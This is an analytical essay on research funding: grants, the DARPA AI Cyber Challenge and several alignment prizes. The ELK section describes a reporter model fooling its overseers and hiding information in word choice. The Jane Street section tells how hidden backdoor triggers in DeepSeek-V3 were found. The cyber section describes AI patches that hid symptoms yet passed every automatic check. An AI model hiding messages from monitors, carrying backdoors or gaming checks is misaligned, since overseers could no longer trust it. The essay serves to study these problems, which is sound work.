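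There are still good reasons to use reviewers. They can spot an experiment that won't work or a result that somebody has already published. A government also has to show losing applicants and taxpayers that it chose fairly, and a panel is harder to accuse of favouritism than one official. Above all, critics of peer review have rarely shown that another method leads to better choices.

The length and terms of a grant may matter as much as who awards it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of leading biologists. The first group was 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators. The institute, a large US charity, gave them five years of funding, let them change direction and tolerated early failures. The second group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but mostly depended on NIH grants, which were shorter and paid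 for specific projects.

The researchers weighted the second group to resemble the first. They estimated that the Hughes programme increased the scientists' output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, which is what one would expect if the terms encouraged them to take risks. But the institute didn't choose its investigators at random, and it gave them generous budgets as well as freedom, so the length of the funding can't explain the whole difference.

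The Alignment Project's one-year default and monthly milestones are close to the opposite of the Hughes terms. They suit a project like the midtraining experiments, which had a clear question and a method the team could test in months. They suit new theory less well, because a researcher may spend a year on an idea that fails. AISI asked for original work but set terms that reward predictable progress. A funder with a deadline can't give everyone five-year grants, but it could reserve some longer grants for theorists.

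### Whether AI can assess proposals

An AI system that could judge research well would remove much of the shortage. Before relying on the system, a funder could show it pairs of old proposals and check how often it picks the one experts rated higher.

The test has only 92 pairs, so random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, and even the best model was barely distinguishable from that. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

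The experts' ratings would also be an imperfect guide. If experts disagree with each other as much as Pier's reviewers did, some of their preferences are probably a matter of taste, and no model could be expected to match them all. But a model whose true rate of agreement with the experts was only 60% would disagree with them too often for decisions about £1 million grants.

AI can help with work that needs less judgement, such as checking budgets and eligibility, finding earlier research that an applicant has missed, or suggesting reviewers without conflicts of interest. Help with finding reviewers would have been useful to UKRI's overstretched staff during the pandemic. But AI also makes proposals easier to write. If a future call attracts 8,000 applications instead of 800, this help won't be enough, and the funder will need a stricter limit on who can apply or how often.

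## The AI Cyber Challenge: a two-year prize for finding and fixing software flaws

A funder who offers a prize needs a good test but doesn't have to assess proposals. DARPA spent two years building and running such a test for the AI Cyber Challenge, which it announced in August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference. DARPA asked teams for AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in software with no human help. ARPA-H, the health department's counterpart to DARPA, joined in March 2024, after cyberattacks had forced some hospitals to send patients elsewhere. It committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the technology into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

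The systems worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. Banks, utilities and hospitals depend on it, but the people who maintain it often have little time or money. The organisers planted flaws in real projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, had used simplified programs made for the contest.

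### From 42 teams to seven

DARPA accepted 42 teams. Trail of Bits (2024), a security company that competed, counted 39 in the semifinal at DEF CON in August 2024. The top seven teams won $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems. To accept the prize, they had to agree to publish their code after the final (DARPA, 2024).

Much of the prize money worked like a grant. DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each before the semifinal, and the finalists then shared $14 million. Only $8.5 million of the $29.5 million total depended on the final. DARPA therefore carried much of the risk that competitors bear in an ordinary prize, which made it easier for university groups and small firms to stay in. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models.

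The organisers used the semifinal to test their rules. *SoK*, an analysis by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes two faults that the organisers corrected. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for a repair only if it had first proved that the flaw existed, which was unfair to systems that were good at repairing and bad at searching. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the proofs that all the teams had submitted. They also adopted the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software, because adapting each project separately had taken too much work. Three unscored rounds before the final gave everyone a chance to fix their equipment. Zhang and several colleagues belonged to finalist teams, and others worked for the company that helped run the contest, so they had unusually good access to the contest but also a stake in its reputation.

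According to lkmidas (2025), a participant, DARPA first planned to use projects in many programming languages, but the semifinal covered only C and Java programs and the Linux kernel, and the final dropped the kernel. Narrowing the task probably helped DARPA keep to its schedule.

The scored round of the final lasted 142.7 hours, or almost six days. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. Teams couldn't intervene after starting their systems. The systems worked through 48 scored challenges from 24 projects, which together contained 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the AI models couldn't have seen them in their training data.

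### A scoring example

A system could earn points in four ways:

- **Proof:** up to 2 points for an input that triggers a flaw, such as a file that crashes the program.
- **Patch:** up to 6 points for a change to the code that removes the flaw and leaves the program working.
- **Assessment:** up to 1 point for judging correctly whether a warning about a flaw is genuine.
- **Bundle:** up to 7 points for correctly linking the proof, patch and warning that concern the same flaw, and up to 7 points lost for linking them wrongly.

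Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily, to half at the deadline. Each submission's value was multiplied by 0.5 + (time left ÷ twice the time allowed). The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of the system's submissions on that challenge that were accurate.

Suppose a system has 12 hours to search a whole project. It proves a flaw after three hours and earns 0.875 of the 2 available points, or 1.75. It submits a working patch after six hours and earns 0.75 of the 6 available points, or 4.5. Correctly linking the two earns half their sum, 3.125 points, for a total of 9.375. If the system also submitted three patches that fixed nothing, only half of its six submissions would be accurate, so the multiplier would be 0.9375 and the score would drop to 8.79. With nine useless patches, it would drop to 6.41.

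The penalty was deliberately mild at first, to leave room for experiments. A team that submitted one useless patch for every good submission lost only 6%, which probably understates how much a volunteer receiving them would mind. Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, would have come second without the deduction, but only 44% of its submissions were correct. It finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

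### What the systems found

| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 5 | 24 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Flaws that at least one system found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Flaws that at least one system patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The percentages for the final changed after the winners' ceremony. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme manager, Carney, counted 70 planted flaws, of which the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. The organisers later recounted and got 63, which raised both percentages although the systems had found and patched no more than before. The systems patched 68% of all the planted flaws by the new count, although the corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), calls this a share of the flaws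 "identified". They patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

These are combined totals for seven systems, and a software project would be more likely to run one.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, with 11 patches, while it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that the security firm Ada Logics afterwards reproduced 27 issues. The later counts are higher partly because there was more time to check, but they include problems that aren't security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect any kind of error when the software opens a document, so they don't treat an ordinary crash as a vulnerability.

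DARPA's figure of $152 is for a successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle, so it isn't the cost of fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent about $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This counts each flaw once, although several teams often fixed the same one. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent $103,300 and earned 171 points for patches. Each patch earned at most six points, so the team must have fixed at least 29 flaws, for no more than about $3,600 each. That's still cheap if the patches are good, but it leaves out two years of engineers' salaries.

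### Patches that passed every test and were still wrong

An automatic test of a patch usually checks whether the program still builds, whether the input that used to crash it is now harmless, and whether the project's own tests still pass. To find out how much these checks miss, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents a triggering input for each of the 63 planted flaws, then had experts read the agents' patches that passed.

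| | Passed every automatic check | Wrong on manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent from Team Atlanta | 57 | 26 (46%) |

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, an agent might stop an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds but leave the mistake that kept it running. Other patches changed what the program did. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error the project's tests didn't cover.

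The best finalists did better, with 16% to 21% of their patches wrong, according to Zhang and colleagues. Several of these systems tested each patch against many crashing inputs, or attacked the repaired program for a few minutes, before submitting it. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers also checked patches by hand after the final, so the official count of 43 doesn't rest on automatic tests alone. But a project that installs one of these systems won't have DARPA's reviewers. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation reports that researchers later read 630 AI-written patches and found that 20% to 40% were wrong in this way.

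Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, but checking them took a person-week of expert time. If that ratio is typical, cheaper AI won't make the whole process much cheaper until something also replaces the experts. An assurance researcher who runs a contest for safety tools would likewise need to budget for people to examine the winning entries.

### A contest that engineering decided

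Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, because several rival systems had stopped working properly.

| Team | Score | Correct submissions | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | Failed on every challenge from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | Stopped making progress partway, probably because a disk filled up |
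| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | Probably the same disk problem, and bursts of wrong patches |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | Bursts of wrong patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | Wrong settings for its AI budget, among other faults |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | A bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | Its central computer ran out of memory and never recovered |

The disk problem probably began with Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of space after a system had prepared it for testing. The bug was especially harmful to 42-b3yond-6ug, which earned more points than any team except Team Atlanta for proving that flaws existed, but few for patching them.

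A low score could therefore result from a weak method or a crashed server, and the records teams sent to the organisers often don't show which. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout. This is a problem for a funder who wants to learn which research ideas work best. An ordinary research programme could have restarted the crashed systems and compared the methods again.

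Reliability matters to users too, and a contest that ignored it would have rewarded fragile demonstrations. But the ban on human contact made reliability count for more than it would in practice, where someone would notice a full disk and clear it. DARPA could have published a second, unscored comparison in which engineers could restart their systems.

### How much came from better models

The share of flaws patched rose from 25% in the semifinal to 68% in the final a year later, but the two rounds were different tests, so the increase is not a reliable measure of research progress. Finalists had far larger budgets and an easier format, and no longer had to handle the Linux kernel. They also relied heavily on AI models that didn't exist at the time of the semifinal, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

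Running the 2024 systems with the 2025 models on the same flaws would be the cleanest way to separate these causes. Zhang and colleagues didn't do that, but their other experiments give a rough idea. Fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing had missed. For 15 of those, the organisers had shown the systems a recent change to the code, and the language models could reason about what the change had broken.

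The two simple agents had correctly patched 36 flaws between them. The finalists patched 27 of these and 16 others. So a basic agent using an AI model from early 2025 could make well over half of the finalists' repairs, as long as someone gave it the crashing input. The other 16 repairs are the best evidence that the teams added something. Trail of Bits also came second while avoiding the most powerful models, by dividing each problem into small steps that cheaper models could handle.

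Commercial models have improved much since then. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award to avoid this kind of commercial competition. DARPA's contest finished before such competition arrived, but a funder announcing the same prize today might be paying for something already on sale.

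### After the final

Four teams published their systems on the day of the awards, and the others soon followed. Seven months later, hardly anybody else could use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven in *OSS-CRS* and found that each depended on the contest's cloud computers, which the organisers had shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Each team had also built its own version of the same basic tools, such as software for tracking spending on AI models, and it was hard to combine the best searching method from one system with the best patching method from another.

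Chin and colleagues, some of whom had built the winning system, wrote a common framework that can run such systems on an ordinary computer. They moved part of their own system to it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. The open-source condition had made the code available, but maintainers also need to be able to run it. DARPA might have saved some of this work by requiring a shared format from the start.

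To encourage adoption, DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside a further $1.4 million in prizes for teams that applied their technology to important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000 (about $10,000 per vulnerability).

Work has continued without those prizes. Woeste counted 62 vulnerabilities that the system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had found in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now hosts that system and the common framework.

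So outsiders were benefiting from the results within about three years of DARPA's announcement, much sooner than most users of HACMS did. But in these cases the teams usually ran the systems themselves and sent in what they found. There is less evidence that maintainers have installed the systems for daily use. Many maintainers are wary of AI-written reports. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their reward scheme for bug reports after a flood of unconfirmed ones. The foundation therefore has people check findings before they reach a project.

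### Meeting the date or missing it

The AI Cyber Challenge ended on schedule partly because its main prizes went to the highest-ranked teams, so somebody would win in August 2025 however badly the systems worked. Two older contests required teams to meet a minimum standard, and neither had a winner by its first deadline.

On 13 March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, with $1 million for the team that finished fastest within a time limit. Fifteen vehicles started. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles, and nobody won the prize. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race on 8 October 2005. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

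The first race failed at little cost. DARPA learned how far the technology had to go, the teams learned what broke, and many of them returned with better vehicles 19 months later. A funder with a fixed deadline could do the same by holding the first contest early enough to leave time for a second.

But winning the race was still far from meeting Congress's goal, which was for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. The desert course had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and the army didn't come close to the goal. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. That was 15 years after the race, so a funder with a ten-year deadline would have counted the contest's success as late.

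The Google Lunar XPRIZE fared worse, and its main prize expired unclaimed. Google and the XPRIZE Foundation announced it in September 2007, offering $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. Teams originally had until the end of 2012 to win the full amount. The organisers changed the deadline several times, finally to 31 March 2018. In January 2018 they announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch in time. They had paid out more than $6 million for intermediate achievements.

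Money was a large part of the problem. The Israeli team, SpaceIL, spent roughly $100 million on a lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019, after the contest had ended. The prize would have covered only a fifth of that cost, and only after a successful landing. More time alone couldn't fix this. DARPA dealt with the same problem in advance by paying each of its seven finalists $2 million, though software is also far cheaper to build than a spacecraft. No private company landed a working spacecraft on the Moon until February 2024, more than 16 years after Google's offer, and that company hadn't competed for the prize.

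## Prizes for alignment ideas

The AI Cyber Challenge could automate most of its scoring, because a computer can check whether an input crashes a program. Contests in alignment research have mostly asked for ideas, which people have to read and judge. An early one, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organisers thought that a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time had held it back.

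### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, held a larger contest in January and February 2022 for ways to train an AI model to report honestly what it knows. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

ARC's standard example is a vault with a diamond in it. The owners watch the diamond through a camera, and an AI model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A thief could put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond untouched, then take the real one. The predictor's internal calculations might include the theft even though the video it forecasts looks normal. The owners therefore train a second model, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

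In ordinary cases the owners know the right answer and can use it in training, but two different kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and then the owners can't tell which answer to reward. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that such training gives an AI no reason to prefer the truth to what its questioner thinks is true.

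Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the direct translator. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) then looked for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the method would fail. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already published, even if ARC could break it with a new one. ARC offered $50,000 for an approach it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

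For example, several entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI, since true answers about the vault should contain more information than mistaken ones. ARC replied that the reporter could give the answer a fooled person would expect and hide the extra information in its choice of words. Proposals with this flaw got only an honourable mention. Other entrants blocked the trick by restricting the wording and checking that the answers were consistent. To find a flaw in these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded those proposals prizes.

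ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC was pleasantly surprised by the quality, but most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered. About 90% fell into a few families of ideas, so entrants working separately had repeated each other's work as well as ARC's.

That was a high price for the new ideas alone. But ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and had said in advance that it would reward some ideas it already knew. Judging was harder than ARC expected. It admitted making many fuzzy decisions and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it didn't have time to correct its mistakes.

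### Tasks that larger models got wrong

The Inverse Scaling Prize had a more measurable goal. Language models generally improve as they get larger, and the organisers asked for important tasks on which larger models do worse. Such tasks might reveal where training encourages behaviour people don't want. The contest ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022 and offered up to $250,000 in prizes.

| Prize | Number available | Number awarded |
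|---|---|---|
| Grand Prize, $100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Second Prize, $20,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Third Prize, $5,000 | 10 | 11 |

The first round produced four winners from 43 submissions, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*, and the second produced seven more. The organisers awarded one more Third Prize than they had planned but spent only about $55,000. They explain in *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* that they found no robust, major problem with enough long-term relevance for the Grand Prize. Unlike DARPA, which had to award its main prizes, these organisers could keep the money.

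A computer could check whether scores fell as models grew. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the organisers also ran the tasks on several series of models they had held back, and most of the winning trends appeared there too. But people had to decide whether a task mattered. One winning task told the model to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4. This is a real failure to follow instructions, but it is very different from an AI system pursuing a dangerous goal.

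Some of the trends didn't last. Soon after the contest closed, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the four first-round winners on PaLM, a larger model, and reported that performance recovered on three of them. One of the contest's organisers objected that Google had made some tasks easier, for instance by adding a worked example to the prompt. Wei and colleagues revised their paper to cover all 11 tasks and still found that six trends reversed. In March 2023 GPT-4 reversed the trend on "hindsight neglect", a task in which the model reads about a bet that paid off despite bad odds and judges whether taking it was a good decision.

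Tests on the held-back models could show that a trend was general in 2022, but not whether it would hold in later models. A funder could pay part of a prize immediately and the rest a year later if the result still holds. This wouldn't suit every contest, since a warning about current models can be useful even if it soon goes out of date.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards returned to open-ended questions. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 to anyone who could make progress on two of them.

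The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The second question was how to design an advanced system that won't resist being shut down. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

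The organisers received 118 submissions and awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honorary mentions of $1,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. They would have preferred precise criteria, but thought many of the central problems were still too poorly defined for that. They designed the contest to get more people thinking about these problems rather than to attract established researchers. The 118 submissions were a reasonable result by that standard, but the count doesn't measure progress towards a solution.

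### Jane Street's hidden triggers

A puzzle with a definite answer avoids most arguments about judging. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street, working with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, offered $50,000 in prizes for finding triggers it had hidden in AI models. It used three versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, about 75 times as many as the largest models in TrojAI. It also provided a seven-billion-parameter model for practice. Entrants could download the weights or send prompts to copies hosted by Jane Street.

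*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant, tushard, reports the official results. About 15 people solved the practice model, which output the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of π. Three people fully solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two.

When given a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of cells, the first large model responded with the next position. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how its author, an astrophysicist new to this kind of research, found the behaviour on the last day by comparing the model's weights with those of ordinary DeepSeek-V3. The altered weights pointed to fragments of text such as "O" and ".O", and the author used Google's Gemini model to help work out what they meant. An auditor could try the same comparison, although it works best with a clean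 copy of the model.

Several other entrants found convincing wrong answers. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reported solving all three large models. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes seemingly nonsensical strings that made the models repeat particular words endlessly. As a sensible control, his team checked that the same search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3. But the hidden output the team proposed for the first model, "ODE", has nothing to do with the Game of Life.

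Jane Street could reject these answers because it had planted the triggers itself. The contest is useful evidence about how hard it is to find a trigger, but a prize for finding unknown triggers in commercial models would be much harder to judge, because the judges wouldn't know the correct answers.

It also favoured people who could pay for computing. The hosted copies were slow, and one stopped working near the deadline. The astrophysicist spent a few hundred euros on rented computers, and zxsimon's team rented a cloud machine and wrote its own software to run the search on the full-size models. These sums are small compared with the cost of a Moon lander, but they are large enough to put off a student with a good idea.

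### ARC tries a measurable score

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) returned to prizes in 2026 with a contest that a computer could score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes ARC's earlier contests as "either more pedagogical or less central" to its research plans.

Entrants receive the weights of a small, randomly generated neural network, *M*, and must estimate its average output, E[*M*(*X*)], where *X* is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. The obvious method is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results, but ARC wants methods that calculate the answer from the weights. It hopes eventually to use such methods to check whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some rare situation. Sampling might never produce that situation, and a clever system might recognise that it was being tested.

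The winner is the entry with the smallest error within a computing budget. The first main phase opened on 18 June 2026 with $50,000 in prizes, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced. ARC had strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling, but the leading entries mostly used refined versions of it. Entrants met the stated goal without doing the research ARC most wanted.

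ARC responded by changing the test for the second phase, which offered another $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that ARC used networks four times as wide and half as deep to make its preferred methods more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October.

Another risk was that entrants would cheat. ARC warned at the start that they could tamper with the software that counted their computing. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computing on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that somebody had tuned it to the public networks. AIcrowd, the company running the contest, scored entries on 50 networks of each kind to compare the results. For the second phase it banned many programming techniques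 and added automated checks, followed where necessary by reviews by AI agents and then humans.

The contest also gave entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant called jamesrahenry tried to list every published method. One team had reviewed 1,405 scored submissions and found 864 better than its own, nearly all of them without an explanation of the method. The leaders had published nothing. Two teams had independently built the same set of 66,048 test directions, and five had separately run into the same limit on one family of methods. The census concludes that awarding prizes for contributions rather than scores rewards publishing instead of silence.

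The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had anticipated some of this. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improved ARC's understanding, and entrants had to explain their work. The extra prizes seem to have helped, since an update by jamesrahenry (2026) covers 14 more write-ups that appeared in the five days after the first census, around the deadline for these prizes. But ARC awards them at its discretion, so it again has to read and judge ideas.

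### Would larger prizes work better?

Supporters of prizes expect a lot of new money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which one estimate puts at $37.8 billion. The field has too few grant assessors to allocate even a modest share of that carefully. Supporters argue that a prize would take less of the assessors' time per dollar and would be open to talented people they have never heard of. One proposal is for an AI safety prize of at least $100 million, modelled on the XPRIZE contests.

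Oscar Delaney, in *AI safety prizes* (2026), is more selective. He thinks prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and a solution is easy to check. He most favours prizes for technology that verifies how computing hardware is used, such as a device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them. He doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize. AI control, which tries to keep even a misaligned system from doing harm, suits prizes better than alignment but less well than hardware verification. A funder might offer a prize for a cheap monitoring model that catches a minimum share of a stronger model's malicious actions.

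The contests so far give some support to the claim about talent. ARC judged Holden Karnofsky's proposals worth $15,000, although he had little technical background and spent only 20 to 30 hours on the problem. But he was on ARC's board, so he was ineligible for the money and the organisers already knew him. David Dalrymple, who later designed Safeguarded AI, won $5,000 for an idea he had published before the contest was announced. The astrophysicist in Jane Street's contest is a better example of someone a grant-maker might have overlooked.

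A large prize fund doesn't guarantee more entrants. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered two and a half times as much as the AI Alignment Awards but drew fewer submissions. ARC's latent-knowledge contest drew the most submissions, perhaps because it needed no programming and ARC offered feedback on rough outlines. These results fit one commenter's view, in a reply to Delaney, that funders overrate big prizes and underrate the work of finding entrants, answering them quickly and making it easy to take part.

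The claim about assessors is weaker. The amounts below are approximate, and the range for the AI Alignment Awards comes from its published prize amounts.

| | Entries | Money awarded | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-knowledge contest | 197 | $274,000 | $1,400 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $55,000 | $560 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $57,000–100,000 | $480–850 |
| Alignment Project grants | More than 800 | $36 million | $45,000 |

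The Alignment Project awarded about 30 times as much per application as ARC did per proposal. The comparison is a little unfair to ARC, since AISI also had to read 101 full proposals and has to check its teams' milestones. A funder could also make every prize ten times larger without giving the judges more to read, unless the extra money attracted more entries. But the prize format itself didn't save assessors' time in any of these contests. ARC's judges were its own researchers, who had to look for a flaw in each new idea, which is at least as demanding as reviewing a grant proposal.

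Delaney suggests that funders who pay later could use better AI systems to judge entries. That may happen, but today's models are poor judges of safety proposals. He also argues that a funder with high investment returns could more than double its money by waiting to pay. A reader replied that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do. Otherwise the entrants will discount a future prize just as heavily, and the funder will have to offer more.

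The contests support Delaney's doubts about specifying alignment. ARC could state a precise test in 2026 only by choosing a small mathematical problem that it hopes will lead to methods for real systems. Even then, entrants scored well in a way ARC had hoped to avoid. Nobody has tried Delaney's preferred hardware prize on a comparable scale, so the case for it rests on how much easier it should be to judge. To test an entry, a funder could hire a red team to try to train a model in a data centre fitted with the device, much as hackers attacked the HACMS helicopter.

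Interim prizes would reduce several of these problems. Delaney proposes paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, if the team shares what it has learned. Other teams could then build on the work instead of repeating it. Splitting the credit need not be difficult when people are willing. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one of ARC's early winners said that someone else's comment had made his idea about twice as likely, so he asked ARC to give that person a quarter of his prize.

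One reader of Delaney's post suggested a "rolling hindsight" prize for research whose value takes years to become clear. Ten juries would judge each year's work, one in each of the following ten years, and every jury would award $10 million to whoever had done the most to make things go well. Covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. Later juries would know which results had lasted, unlike the judges of the Inverse Scaling Prize. But the last payments would come 20 years after the start, so the prize wouldn't help a researcher who needs a salary now.

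Hardware teams would need money even earlier, to build a working device. Delaney suggests that a funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that meet a published standard. This would reassure an established manufacturer, but a small team would still need a grant or an investor to pay for its prototype.

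## Focused research organisations and the Lean proof assistant

A team that needs several years' salaries to build one device or program is a poor fit for a prize and usually needs more money than a research grant provides. The focused research organisation (FRO) was a response to this problem. MIT (2025) traces the idea to Ed Boyden's laboratory at the university, where Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne were trying to map the brain. Rodriques proposed a new kind of non-profit in the last chapter of his 2019 doctoral thesis. Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields, found that they had similar trouble paying for medium-sized engineering projects, and co-founded Convergent Research.

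### How Convergent makes an organisation

Convergent starts by asking researchers which missing tool or dataset is holding back their whole field. Marblestone and colleagues think there are perhaps 100 to 200 gaps that an FRO could fill. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview by the Federation of American Scientists, Marblestone says that if an existing institution could do the job with more money, it probably isn't work for an FRO. Founders also have to say exactly what they will build, because a promise to investigate a general area is too vague.

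The next step is to find the founders. Convergent ran its most formal search in the UK with ARIA, the agency behind Safeguarded AI. In *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025), Convergent Research said it planned to open a call in spring 2025 and hoped to launch at least one organisation. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five took part in a six-month residency to develop their plans. Two organisations launched on 21 April 2026, about a year after the call, and still had to hire most of their staff.

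Rodriques and Marblestone originally recommended that funders give an FRO five years of funding upfront, after which it would close or turn into something else. Rodriques now treats five years as a guideline and thinks three or seven can be fine. Convergent tries to raise as much of the budget as possible before launch, because a team working quickly finds it hard to stop and raise money. It would also like funders to pay for small trial versions, so that teams could learn early whether a full-sized FRO was practical.

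After an FRO launches, Convergent sits on its board, deals with its funders and helps it change executives or strategy. Many founders are scientists who have never managed a growing staff, and some find it hard to release a product before it feels perfect. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. Rodriques told FAS that founders with secure funding often make the mistake of thinking they can ignore publishing and fundraising, and so miss criticism that would have improved their work.

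Each FRO plans from the start to hand over its work, which could go to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company. A committee of outside experts helps find users and partners.

### Convergent's record so far

Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions and launched almost a dozen FROs, according to its *About us* page. If nearly all the money went to the FROs, they received an average of roughly $35 million each. The achievements below come mainly from a list Marblestone and colleagues published in autumn 2025.

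| Organisation | Aim | Main results by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio (launched 2021) | Cheaper maps of brain wiring | An imaging method, previewed in 2024 and used on part of a mouse brain |
| Cultivarium (launched 2021) | Growing microbes that laboratories can't yet grow | Software that predicts growing conditions from a genome |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Cheaper protein analysis in single cells | A method that analyses over 27 times as many samples at once |
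| EvE Bio | A map of what existing drugs act on | The largest public dataset of its kind |
| [C]Worthy | Measuring carbon removal in the ocean | Modelling software and a global atlas |
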